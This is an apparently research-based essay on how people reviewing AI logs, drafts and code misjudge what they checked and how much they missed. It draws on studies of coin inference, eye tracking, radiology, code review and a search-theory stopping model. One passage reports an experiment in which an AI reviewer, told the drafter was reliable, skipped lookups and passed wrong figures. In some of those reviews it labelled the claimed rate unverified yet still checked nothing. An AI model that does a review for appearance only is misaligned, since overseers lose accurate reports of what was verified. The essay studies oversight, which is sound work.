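In a statistical analysis of all 12 results the students saw, the proportion of heads influenced their answers nearly six times as much as the number of spins did, although the two should have counted equally.

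When a reviewer checks a few parts of an output and finds no errors, the evidence has the highest possible strength, because everything checked was right, but low weight, because the sample is small. Suppose one reviewer checks eight random claims from an AI and finds them all correct, while another checks 200 and finds five errors. If both began by considering every error rate equally likely, the first should be 90% confident that the next claim is correct, and the second 97%. Someone who judges by strength would be more confident after seeing the eight correct claims. Griffin and Tversky didn't test this case, but it has the same form as the cases they did test.

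In the table, people were overconfident by only eight points after three heads but underconfident by 28 points after 33 spins, so they are not always too sure of what they infer from a sample. A reviewer who has checked a great deal and found a few mistakes may therefore be too pessimistic. In the Tversky manuscript, 85 students chose between two bets about a class of 100. In one, they knew whether most of the class were women or men and won if ten randomly chosen members had the same majority. In the other, they knew the majority among the ten and bet on the class. The chance of winning was the same, but 72% preferred the first bet, which is also a sign of caution about reasoning from a part to the whole.

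In another of the coin experiments, fifty students judged whether a coin was of a type that lands heads 60% of the time or of another type. When the other type was a fair coin and 12 spins had produced seven heads, their median confidence in the 60% type was 55% (the correct figure was 54%). When the other type landed heads only 25% of the time, the same result raised their median confidence to just 65%, although the correct figure was 95%. They seem to have considered mainly how well the result fitted the 60% type, and much less how badly it fitted the alternative.

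This habit could instead make a reviewer overconfident. When her check finds no errors, she may notice that this fits a flawless report but overlook that a report with a few false claims would often pass too, and so treat the check as stronger evidence than it is. With the coins, this overconfidence was slight, at most five points.

### Article previews and short lessons

*A Little Bit of Knowledge* (Anspach, Jennings and Arceneaux, 2019) compared people who had read all, a little or none of a news article. Of 990 American adults, 320 read a Washington Post article about a survey on the safety of genetically modified food, 319 saw an imitation Facebook feed with previews of four articles, including this one, and 351 saw neither. All answered six factual questions and said how many they thought they had got right. The full article contained the answers to five questions, and the preview contained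 the answers to three. Overconfidence was the number of answers a person believed were correct minus the number that were correct.

The paper's abstract is correct that people who read only previews think they know more than they do, but people who had seen nothing overrated themselves more. According to the paper's regression, a typical person who had seen nothing got 1.8 answers right but believed it was 2.7. A typical preview reader got 2.1 right and also believed it was 2.7. Readers of the full article got 3.7 right and estimated their score almost exactly.

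Preview readers with a higher "need for affect" (a liking for strong emotions that tends to go with firm opinions) overrated their knowledge more than other preview readers did, although they knew no more. The trait made no difference in the other two groups. By the paper's estimates, only people well above average on the trait would be more overconfident after a preview than after seeing nothing.

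The study by Anspach and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that reading a small part of a text generally inflates confidence. The imitation feed drew no attention to the food article, and only 29% of participants picked it as the one they would click, so some may have barely read the preview. The questions also tested what people knew about a topic. They didn't ask people to judge whether the unread part of a document was right, as a reviewer has to.

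Knowing a little about a subject may put a reviewer at greater risk of overconfidence than reading only part of a log. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes two experiments in which participants diagnosed illnesses from symptoms, and concludes that even brief exposure to relevant knowledge can make people substantially overconfident. Participants with a little knowledge were less accurate than those with none and those with more when they had to go through all the information, but accuracy did not differ between the groups when participants could stop whenever they liked. The participants with a little knowledge resemble a reviewer who knows a little about tax law, however much of the log she reads.

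### Neglect or extrapolation?

The best evidence for neglect is the experiment in which students rated the other side of a lawsuit. They can't have assumed that the unseen arguments resembled the ones they had read, since the other side was sure to argue the opposite. If they had already been considering those arguments, a single question about them would probably not have changed their predictions so much. The school experiment fits neglect and extrapolation equally well, because someone who never wondered what the article left out would give the same answers as someone who wondered and decided that it was probably a fair summary.

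The coin experiments bear more on extrapolation. The students saw the whole sample and knew that the question was about the coin, so they could hardly have overlooked that they were making an inference. Their mistake was misjudging how strong a conclusion a sample of a given size could support. A reviewer could make the same mistake even if she knew exactly which steps she hadn't read.

People don't always assume that a missing part resembles the rest. Brenner and colleagues cite several studies in which people valued an incompletely described option less than a fully described one, as if they had filled the gap with a below-average value. This suggests that a visible gap can make people more cautious.

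Research on vision offers a rough parallel. *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* reports that people have low confidence about partly hidden objects, and suggests that awareness of the missing information affects confidence. *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision* concerns a gap that people don't notice. In dim light, they see poorly at the center of their gaze, and the visual system fills in the center from its surroundings. The study found that people were overconfident about what they saw there, and cites earlier work in which people trusted the filled-in image at the eye's blind spot more than a real one. Judging a log is much slower and more deliberate than seeing, so this is only a hint that a reviewer's confidence may depend on whether they can see the gap.

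Extrapolation can be reasonable. If the engineer picked her eight steps at random and would have noticed any error, the rule of succession supports 90% confidence that any one unread step is correct, but only 22% confidence that all 32 are. It would be a mistake to ignore the eight steps when judging the rest.

A reviewer has less reason to extrapolate from the steps she read if the unread steps involve a different kind of work. If the eight steps she read all concern ordinary sales and the agent edited the refund code in step 30, she can learn little about refunds from them. Reading step 30 might change that, but a reminder that it exists won't.

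## Do reviewers know what they examined and what they missed?

To allow for the steps she hasn't checked, the engineer has to know which ones they are. This seems easy if she checked eight numbered steps out of 40. It's harder if she scrolled through the log, stopped where something caught her eye, and has to tell a colleague an hour later how much she covered. She also needs to know roughly how many errors she missed in the steps she did read. Researchers in vision, radiology and software inspection have compared people's answers to such questions with an objective record. None of the tasks they studied involved AI, and some were very different from reading a log.

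### Remembering where one looked

In *You think you know where you looked?*, Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe (2016) used an eye tracker to record people's fixations, the points where their gaze came to rest, as they viewed natural or artificial scenes to spot a change or search for something. On a quarter of the trials, participants also had to click on the places where they thought they had just looked. They could do better than random clicking without remembering their own gaze, since anybody can guess that people look at a face before a blank wall. A stricter test compared their memory with their guesses about where someone else would have looked. Their memory of their own gaze was not significantly better than those guesses.

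In a follow-up, *Even if I showed you where you looked*, Kok and colleagues (2017) had 17 people search "Where's Waldo" pictures for three seconds at a time. On a third of the trials, participants clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. The areas around their clicks overlapped with the areas around their recorded fixations by 26%, compared with 21% by chance and a ceiling of 66%, so memory took people only about a ninth of the way from chance to the ceiling. Lighting up the spot they were looking at during the search raised the overlap to just 28%. This poor self-knowledge can cause practical problems. Wolfe (2021), in *Visual Perception*, discusses a technological advance that makes one type of target easier to find and another harder, and attributes part of the problem to people not knowing where they have looked.

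In *People are unable to recognize or report on their own eye movements*, Clarke, Mahon and colleagues showed 31 people photographs for three seconds each and had them name about five objects from each one. After half of the photographs, they also asked whether the person had looked directly at a particular object. The answers depended more on whether people had named the object than on whether they had looked at it. According to the researchers' statistical model, people claimed to have looked at an object 63% of the time if they had named it but never looked directly at it, and 33% of the time if they had looked at it but not named it.

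People seem to assume that if they remember an object, they must have looked at it. They are often right. Participants had looked at 71% of the objects they had named and were asked about. But they had also looked at 56% of the objects they hadn't named, and they mostly denied looking at those. Self-reports can therefore be wrong in both directions. The engineer loses a little time if she rereads a step she forgot, but she will put too much confidence in a step she wrongly believes she read.

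In another of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, people searched crowded cartoon scenes and later saw each scene with two eye paths drawn over it, their own and another person's. They couldn't tell which was theirs when the other person had searched for the same target. When the other person had searched for something else, they chose correctly 64% to 77% of the time, probably by working out which path fitted the task they remembered.

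People's eye movements suggest that they keep some record of where they have looked. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, a review of research on reading three-dimensional scans, reports that people are slower to look back at a place they have already viewed and tend to keep moving their eyes in the same direction. But they apparently can't use this record when asked what they covered.

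### Looking without noticing

Even if a reviewer remembered exactly where she had looked, she wouldn't know what she had missed. In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules, which are small growths that can be cancerous. A CT scan shows the chest as a stack of slices. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, each radiologist read five scans of 100 to 500 slices each, with an average of ten nodules per scan. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average nodule, which faded in and out over five slices.

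Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't report the gorilla. They had spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices that contained it, and the eye tracker showed that 12 of the 20 had looked directly at it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla* reports that they scrolled past it more than four times on average, and that they all saw it when the researchers showed them the image again. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something obvious while busy with another task.

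A reviewer can also miss something because she never looked at it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* calls this a search error. A record of the slices or steps a reviewer opened would reveal some search errors, which she could correct by going back. The same record would be misleading about the gorilla, because it would show that most of the radiologists had spent plenty of time on the slices where it appeared. They could also have said honestly that they had looked at those slices.

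Missing something unexpected is easier to excuse when it doesn't matter to the task, as with the gorilla. The radiologists were looking for nodules, and they found far more of them than untrained volunteers did. Their expertise also seemed to help slightly with the gorilla, which four of them reported and none of the volunteers did. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, by contrast, Robson and Tangen (2023) found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print, and took this as a probable sign of skill at filtering out what doesn't matter. However, some of the five radiology studies covered by *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, used unexpected findings that matter to patients, such as a large breast mass.

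An engineer looking for rounding errors could likewise read step 30 carefully and not notice that one of its commands also deletes a folder. She would count the step as examined, though she had examined it only for rounding errors. Her coverage may therefore be 20% for rounding errors but close to zero for faults she wasn't thinking about.

### Missing a second error after finding the first

After finding one abnormality in an image, a radiologist can be less likely to report a second than if the second were the only one there. Radiologists noticed this in the 1960s and called it "satisfaction of search" because they supposed that someone who finds an abnormality feels satisfied and stops looking too early.

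According to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, nobody tested this explanation for about 30 years. Berbaum and colleagues then timed radiologists as they read chest X-rays. If people stop once they find something, they should finish sooner on images with several abnormalities, because they will find the first one sooner. Instead, the radiologists spent as long on these images as on those with one abnormality.

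It is still unsettled whether people miss a second target because they stop searching too early. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* treats that explanation as refuted and mentions a more neutral name for the misses, "subsequent search misses". But in the more recent *Satisfaction of search*, which used a task modeled on reading medical images, missing a second target was associated with stopping early. Early stopping may have caused those misses, or people may have stopped sooner on images where nothing else stood out.

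Researchers have also suggested why someone who finds one abnormality may miss others even without stopping the search early. She may keep looking for more of the same kind and pass over other kinds. Remembering the first one may also use up attention she needs for the rest of the search. If either explanation is correct, a reviewer can't tell from the time she spent whether she searched the rest as well as usual.

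Suppose the engineer finds a wrong tax rate in step nine. She now has more reason to expect errors elsewhere, and if satisfaction of search also affects people who read logs, she is less likely to notice them. For both reasons, she should be less confident in the steps she passes afterwards, though catching the error may well make her feel that her review is working.

### Inspectors' estimates of what they missed

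Inspectors may have a sense of how many errors they overlooked, even though they can't list them. *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999) tested this with 30 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, a German maker of telecommunications systems. Each developer worked alone through one of three pieces of code, 375 to 666 lines long, using a one-page checklist of 27 questions. The code's author or another experienced developer had planted typical defects in it. The three pieces contained 8, 10 and 11 defects, including a few that had not been planted but that participants found.

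Each developer then estimated what percentage of the defects they had found. This also gives an estimate of the total:

$$\hat{D} = \frac{F}{\hat{E}}$$

Here *F* is the number of defects found and $\hat{E}$ is the fraction of all defects the inspector thinks they have found. In the paper's example, an inspector has found 15 defects and thinks they are 75% of the total. This implies 20 defects in all, so five remain.

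The median error in the implied total was zero, so the developers as a group did not tend to overestimate or underestimate. The middle half of the errors ran from 25% too low to 21% too high, and about a quarter of the developers were further off in each direction. Suppose a developer has found five of ten defects. If her implied total is 25% too low, she believes she has found 67% of them, and if it is 21% too high, she believes she has found 41%. One developer greatly overestimated the total, perhaps because they normally worked on a different platform and were unsure of the code. More experienced developers did not give detectably better estimates, although a modest difference could easily be missed in a sample of 30.

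El Emam and colleagues also tested whether the estimates were good enough for deciding when to inspect code again. They compared decisions based on the estimates with Bosch's usual practice, which was almost never to reinspect. When the quality standard was lenient, the estimates made little difference, because passing the code was nearly always right. When it was strict, decisions based on the estimates were right much more often than the usual practice, but always reinspecting would also have beaten that practice. Still, the estimates took almost no effort to collect and were rarely worse than having no estimate.

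An earlier study by Selby, which El Emam and colleagues cite, also found that people had some insight into their own performance. Among those who tested programs by reading the code, the share of faults they thought they had found correlated at 0.79 with the share they had actually found. This is evidence of good discrimination, since people who found a larger share also tended to think they had. But it is weak evidence of calibration, because the correlation would be just as high if everyone had overestimated their share by 20 points.

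These results are less helpful when a reviewer finds no errors. *F* is then zero, so the formula estimates zero defects in total whether she thinks she catches 90% of them or 10%. The Bosch developers knew they were taking part in a defect-finding exercise. They could judge their performance partly by how many defects they had found and how hard those were to find, but a reviewer who has found no errors cannot do this.

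Careful reading also misses many errors in spreadsheets. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. He tried to prevent hasty work, but students working alone found only 63% of the errors. If each student had an independent 63% chance of finding each error, only about one in 40 would have found all eight alone. Yet Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, singles out this kind of cell-by-cell inspection among the proposed remedies.

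People who build spreadsheets tend to be much too confident in them. In a 1987 experiment by Brown and Gould, the builders rated their confidence at about four on a five-point scale, although every one of them had made at least one error without detecting it. That rating can't be converted into a probability, so the size of their overconfidence is uncertain.

These builders were judging their own work, which may partly explain why they look so much less realistic than the Bosch developers. The wording of the question may also matter, because asking people what percentage of the defects they found reminds them that they probably missed some, while asking how confident they are in a spreadsheet does not. Similarly, in the experiment by Brenner and colleagues, asking students to rate the other side of a lawsuit made their predictions less one-sided.

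### From images and code to logs

The gaze experiments probably underestimate how well a reviewer can say which steps of a log she opened. Eyes move several times a second, mostly without any decision, whereas a reviewer deliberately clicks to open a step and may keep it on the screen for a minute. The software can also record which steps she opened, so nobody has to rely on her memory.

The engineer's memory of what she did within a step is less trustworthy. If a command produced 200 lines of output, she may not know later whether she read them all or only the last few. Her coverage depends on this, because a skimmed step doesn't count as examined. People in Clarke and colleagues' experiment tended to claim that they had looked at whatever they remembered, so an engineer who read in an agent's summary that the tests passed might later believe that she saw them run. This is a guess, since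 none of these experiments gave people a summary of what they were about to look at.

Inattentional blindness seems likely to affect reading too, but researchers have mostly studied it with images. In 2021, Kates, Perche and colleagues noted in *Don't blink* that nobody had studied it in people reviewing written radiology reports. The software and spreadsheet studies are closer to the review of AI work, because participants had to follow code or formulas and decide whether they were right. These studies also give some reason to trust reviewers' estimates of how much they missed, at least when the reviewers have found some errors, someone asks them directly, and their estimates are averaged over a group.

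A reviewer's account of her coverage is best treated as a rough estimate unless there is a record of what she opened or a test of how well she finds errors. Even moderate mistakes matter, because coverage and detection rate multiply. Suppose the engineer says that she checked half of the steps in a log, chosen at random, and would have caught 80% of the errors in them. She would then expect to have caught 40% of all the errors in the log. If she really checked only 30% of the steps and catches 60% of the errors in what she checks, she should expect to have caught 18%.

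## How do reviewers choose what to check and when to stop?

The eight steps the engineer checked are a better guide to the other 32 if she picked them at random than if she skipped the rest because they came late in the log, looked ordinary or would have made her late for another review. The mathematics of search gives a standard for how long she should look. Researchers have also studied what people do instead, though mostly in fields other than AI review.

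### When to stop checking

Lijo, who contributed the thought experiment about the two analysts, treats checking as a search. An AI's draft contains an error with probability *q*, and the reviewer reads steadily without knowing where the error might be. If there is one, her chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

Here κ is the average time to find an error. If κ is five minutes, the reviewer has a 63% chance of finding an existing error within five minutes and an 86% chance within ten. The second five minutes add less because she has probably found the error already. The formula comes from B. O. Koopman, who used it in a 1946 US Navy report on search.

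An error she finds costs *R* minutes to repair. An error she misses costs *c* minutes later on. The expected cost of the review, in minutes, is therefore

$$V + q\,[\,s(V)\,R + (1 - s(V))\,c\,]$$

She should go on checking as long as another minute saves more than a minute. After *V* minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error she hasn't found is $q e^{-V/\kappa}$. Another minute turns it up at a rate of 1/κ, and finding it saves *c* − *R*. She should stop when the expected saving has fallen to one minute:

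$$\frac{q\,e^{-V/\kappa}\,(c-R)}{\kappa} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

If the error rate is below $q^\dagger$, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and she shouldn't check at all.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so $q^\dagger$ is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table compares two reviewers of an AI that gets 10% of its drafts wrong, one who knows this and one who believes the figure is 1%. The last two rows apply Bayes' rule to a check that found nothing.

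| | Believes 10% (correct) | Believes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time | 12.3 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Chance of finding an error that is there | 92% | 15% |
| Drafts that go out with an error | 0.85% | 8.5% |
| Own confidence after a clean check | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Warranted confidence after a clean check | 99.1% | 91.4% |

The second reviewer lets ten times as many errors through, but the two end up almost equally confident because each stops when they think the remaining risk has fallen to the same level. A manager who asked both how sure they were could not tell from their answers who had checked properly, even though the second reviewer is overconfident by nearly eight points.

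The second reviewer's total is about 33 minutes worse per draft once the later effects of missed errors are counted, though this reviewer also looks more efficient because each review takes about 12 minutes less. Overestimating the AI's error rate tenfold adds only about seven minutes per draft, so a reviewer who is unsure of the rate should lean towards a higher estimate.

A less obvious result is that a better AI doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its error rate falls below $q^\dagger$. Above that level, a reviewer with correct beliefs checks less as the AI improves, and 0.85% of drafts go out wrong whether the AI errs on 30% of them or 2%. (Knowing that an AI has got below the threshold takes hundreds of clean audits, as calculated earlier.)

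Koopman later extended the theory to searches over several places. The best plan searches only the places that are likely enough to contain the target, and it leaves the same risk in each. Suppose the engineer gives the refund code a 20% chance of containing an error, the tax tables 5% and the code that formats receipts 0.5%, with the same costs as before. She should spend about 16 minutes on the refund code, nine on the tax tables and none on the receipt code. The risk in each of the first two parts is then 0.85%, and the unexamined part is the safest of the three. But her confidence in the receipt code depends entirely on her initial estimate. If its true risk is 5%, it is about six times as risky as either of the other parts.

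The model assumes at most one important error per draft, no false alarms and repairs that always work. Lijo reports that the logarithmic formula fails for other detection curves, but that a reviewer who trusts the AI too much still never checks longer or misses fewer errors than one with correct beliefs. The model also counts every minute equally, whoever loses it. If the reviewer herself would lose only 60 of the 600 minutes, her private threshold is 5/50, or 10%, and she gains nothing by checking the drafts in the table, which is one argument for holding reviewers accountable. The paper is an unreviewed, single-author preprint from October 2026, prepared with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude.

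### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on AI reviewers. Each draft was a brief giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all, from filings the companies made after the AI models' training data ended. A draft had either no error or one planted wrong figure. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered all the figures. Under its instructions, a lookup counted as three minutes and a missed error as 600, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

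In 120 of the reviews, the instructions gave the true error rate. When it was 2%, reviewers checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. They checked every line in 54% of the reviews at 5%, and in all of them at 10% or more. The average number of lookups rose with the error rate, as the model predicts, but in 96% of the reviews, reviewers made either no lookups or all nine, even though a partial check can be useful. In another part of the experiment, a single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, about twice as many as checking a randomly chosen line would have exposed.

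Lijo tested over-trust with 40 drafts, 30% of which were wrong. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer looked something up every time and no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A third version gave the 3% rate but also told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified but checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs went out wrong.

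The software recorded every lookup, so Lijo could separate errors the reviewer never looked for from errors it looked at and accepted. The reviewer had never looked for any of the 16 errors it missed. Whenever it opened a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure.

The experiment tested one AI model, so it provides no direct evidence about people. The model's instructions included the costs, and it often wrote out the calculation before deciding. A human reviewer rarely knows κ or *c*, and may look straight at an error without noticing it, as the radiologists did with the gorilla.

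### Checking what looks wrong

People say they weigh some of the factors in the model. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT and similar systems. Of those who used them, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% selectively and 11% never. One participant was more likely to check when a mistake would matter more, when they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when the answer seemed illogical. The first reason concerns the consequences of a missed error, and the others mostly concern how likely an error is.

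Several participants relied mainly on the last reason and checked only answers that seemed wrong, unclear or strange. This works if wrong answers usually look strange, but Ryser and colleagues define a hallucination as an output that is incorrect but plausible. A reviewer who checks only what looks odd will miss errors that look fine, however many odd claims she checks. If all the odd claims turn out to be right, she has learned that her suspicions were wrong this time, but very little about the claims she didn't suspect.

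The 38% figure probably overstates how many people actually check everything. Some participants who claimed to verify all output also said that they accepted the AI's summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email. They cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. The two surveys may have asked different questions, so the gap between their figures may mostly reflect wording.

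### The order of the files

Reviewers can also leave a part unexamined without deciding to. Programmers usually submit changes as a pull request, a set of edited files that a colleague reviews before the changes become part of the program. Review tools normally list the files alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects and found that files lower in the list received fewer comments, even after accounting for the size of the changes and whether the file was a test.

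Files at the top might simply need more comments, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review five files of similar length, without saying that two contained planted errors. The two faulty files came first and last, and two groups saw them in opposite orders. One error was a condition that left out one level of customer discount. When it was in the first file, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it was in the last. The other error was a missing command that made the program charge the wrong shipping cost. Participants found it 52% of the time in the first file and 43% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance.

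The first file was visible on participants' screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Afterwards, about three-quarters said a file's position had not affected whether they found the errors. They can't have been entirely right about the discount error, though no individual could have known what they would have found in a different order. A reviewer who assumes she read every file equally well will therefore be too confident about the later ones, even if she covered all of them.

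The effect looks much smaller in the history of real projects. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests in *Does Order Matter?*. When programmers changed a file again in the next pull request, the change was part of a bug fix for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in 30th, and the correlation with position was only about 0.02. A later bug fix is a crude sign that a reviewer missed something, and many reviewers don't follow the listed order, so a real effect on attention could largely disappear in such data.

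Rahman and colleagues also found that each additional file in a pull request cut the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. Files with comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, and if anything slightly more likely, probably because reviewers comment more on difficult or risky code. A comment is therefore poor evidence that a file is sound, even though it shows that somebody looked at it.

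Agent logs are also ordered, usually chronologically. If attention fades in the same way, an engineer who reads from the top will examine the plan and the first searches more carefully than the final edits. None of these studies used logs, so this is only a plausible guess.

### Errors that are rare

In the model, a reviewer checks less when errors are less common, so she catches a smaller share of them. With Lijo's costs and correct beliefs, she catches 92% of errors when 10% of drafts are wrong, 58% when 2% are and 15% when 1% are. People searching images also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures and found that they became strikingly inaccurate when few pictures contained one. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*,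 cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task quadrupled the share of targets that people missed.

Players in a game that involved searching luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item also missed rare items more often than common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that they spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

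It isn't clear that economizing on effort explains all this. Sometimes people get so used to answering "nothing there" that they respond too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches in which 10% or 50% of the pictures contained a target, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). A reviewer who chooses to spend less time on a reliable AI can allow for that when she states her confidence, but she may not know to do so if her mind has wandered.

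If targets in baggage screening become 50 times rarer and screeners miss four times as large a share of them, a bag that passes is still at least 12 times less likely to contain one (ignoring false alarms). Confidence in each passed bag should therefore go up, even though the search has become worse. But a detection rate from one setting shouldn't be carried over to another. An engineer who caught 80% of the errors in a poor agent's work can't assume that she will catch 80% of the few errors a good agent makes. That assumption would lead her to read too much into a check that finds nothing.

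These experiments used images, which people typically search in seconds. Reading code takes longer and requires reasoning, so the size of the effect may be quite different. But as errors become rarer, AI work is moving towards the conditions that produce the effect.

### More code per reviewer

In the standard model, a minute of checking counts as one minute, but a reviewer with a queue may have to count it as more. If each minute on one draft displaces two minutes' worth of other work, she should stop about three and a half minutes sooner in Lijo's example, and about twice as many errors will get through.

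*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to complete twice as many pull requests with the help of AI. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

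The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half still received only an approval without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading or none, so these records can't show how much coverage fell.

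The company merged nearly the same share of pull requests as before, which means much more code went into its products without human review. Engineers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. Less review may have been a reasonable response to better code, but He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit its engineers' use of it.

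*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in public code from 224 organizations involved in AI, humans reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported that the volume of AI-assisted code can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help review it didn't report less difficulty keeping up.

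### When a tool marks some of the parts

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Such a tool comments on only some lines, so the human reviewer has to decide how to interpret the lines without comments.

Radiologists have faced this problem for decades. Computer-aided detection programs mark places on a mammogram that may be cancer. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 readers 60 cases, half of them with cancer, along with the program's marks. They chose the cases so that the program was wrong on half of the cancers. Another 19 readers saw the same cases without marks. On average, the readers with marks detected a smaller share of the cancers, and the difference was greatest for those the program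 had failed to mark correctly.

Real programs are wrong less often, so the study doesn't show that marks do harm overall. The two groups also had different readers, and Alberdi and colleagues added the second group to clarify unexpected results from the first. But later research supports the main point. *The message matters* summarizes experiments in which people missed fewer cancers with the program than without it when its marks were correct, but more when it marked nothing or marked the wrong place.

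A tool can therefore improve a review overall while worsening it in the parts it leaves unmarked. For example, a reviewer might find 75% of errors on her own. With a tool that marks 80% of the errors, she might find 95% of the marked ones but only 40% of the others. Her overall detection rate would rise to 84%, but her rate for unmarked errors would fall from 75% to 40%. If she found no errors in the unmarked part, she would then have weaker grounds for confidence in it than if she had found none without the tool.

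Marks can also change what people believe about parts they haven't examined. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false news headlines made people more inclined to believe the headlines without warnings, which they called the implied truth effect. Neither this experiment nor the mammography studies used AI-written text or code, and people can read a headline in full. But a reviewer who sees comments on three of ten files could easily become more confident in the other seven for the same reason.

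Inferring that an unmarked claim is true is partly justified if the tool examined every claim. Suppose 10% of the claims in a report are false, and a tool marks 60% of the false ones and none of the true ones. The chance that an unmarked claim is false falls from 10% to 4.3%. If the tool stopped halfway through the report, the unmarked claims in the second half are still 10% likely to be false, but they look the same on the page as the claims the tool checked and passed.

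## Does checking an AI's answer make people's confidence more accurate?

Checking should raise a reviewer's confidence in correct answers and lower it in wrong ones. Researchers have tested this mainly with answers short enough to read in full. They asked people how confident they were in the whole answer, never separately about the claims they hadn't looked up, so the results apply only indirectly to an engineer judging 32 log steps she hasn't read. But her task is harder, so if 20 minutes of checking does little to make people's confidence in one short answer more accurate, checking a fifth of a log probably won't help her much more in judging the rest.

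Checking an AI's answer can change how often people end up with the right answer, how many of the AI's wrong answers they catch, and how confident they are. In the experiments below, one of these often changed without the others, and sometimes they changed in opposite directions.

### Twenty minutes of research per answer

For *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers and gave each of them 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. In one question, the options were two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed by a single word.

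Participants stated a probability three times for each question. They based the first on their own knowledge. They gave the second after reading GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They gave the third after researching the question online for about 20 minutes without using other AI systems. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer.

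Participants' research did not visibly improve their accuracy. Those without the list favored the right answer 74% of the time, and those with it 73%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so anyone who accepted every answer without checking would have matched that score and saved about 16 hours. Since participants were no more accurate than GPT-4, they must have rejected, on average, roughly one right answer for every wrong answer they caught.

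Their confidence changed much more. In both groups, confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when participants read it and rose again after the research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues' published averages and regression results allow a rough estimate of confidence in the group without the list.

| Confidence in GPT-4's answer | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
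| First guess | 53% | 47% |
| After reading the answer | 72% | 66% |
| After research | 89% | 75% |

The estimate assumes that participants' first guesses were equally good on both kinds of question, and that just reading GPT-4's answer didn't help them tell whether it was right. The researchers averaged log odds, and the table converts those averages back into percentages. Ordinary averages of the percentages would probably be closer to 50%.

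According to these figures, participants' research made them somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between their confidence in right answers and in wrong ones grew from about 6 points to 14, and the published analysis confirms that confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong. But they still became more confident in the wrong answers, when they should have become less confident.

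### Was the extra confidence reasonable?

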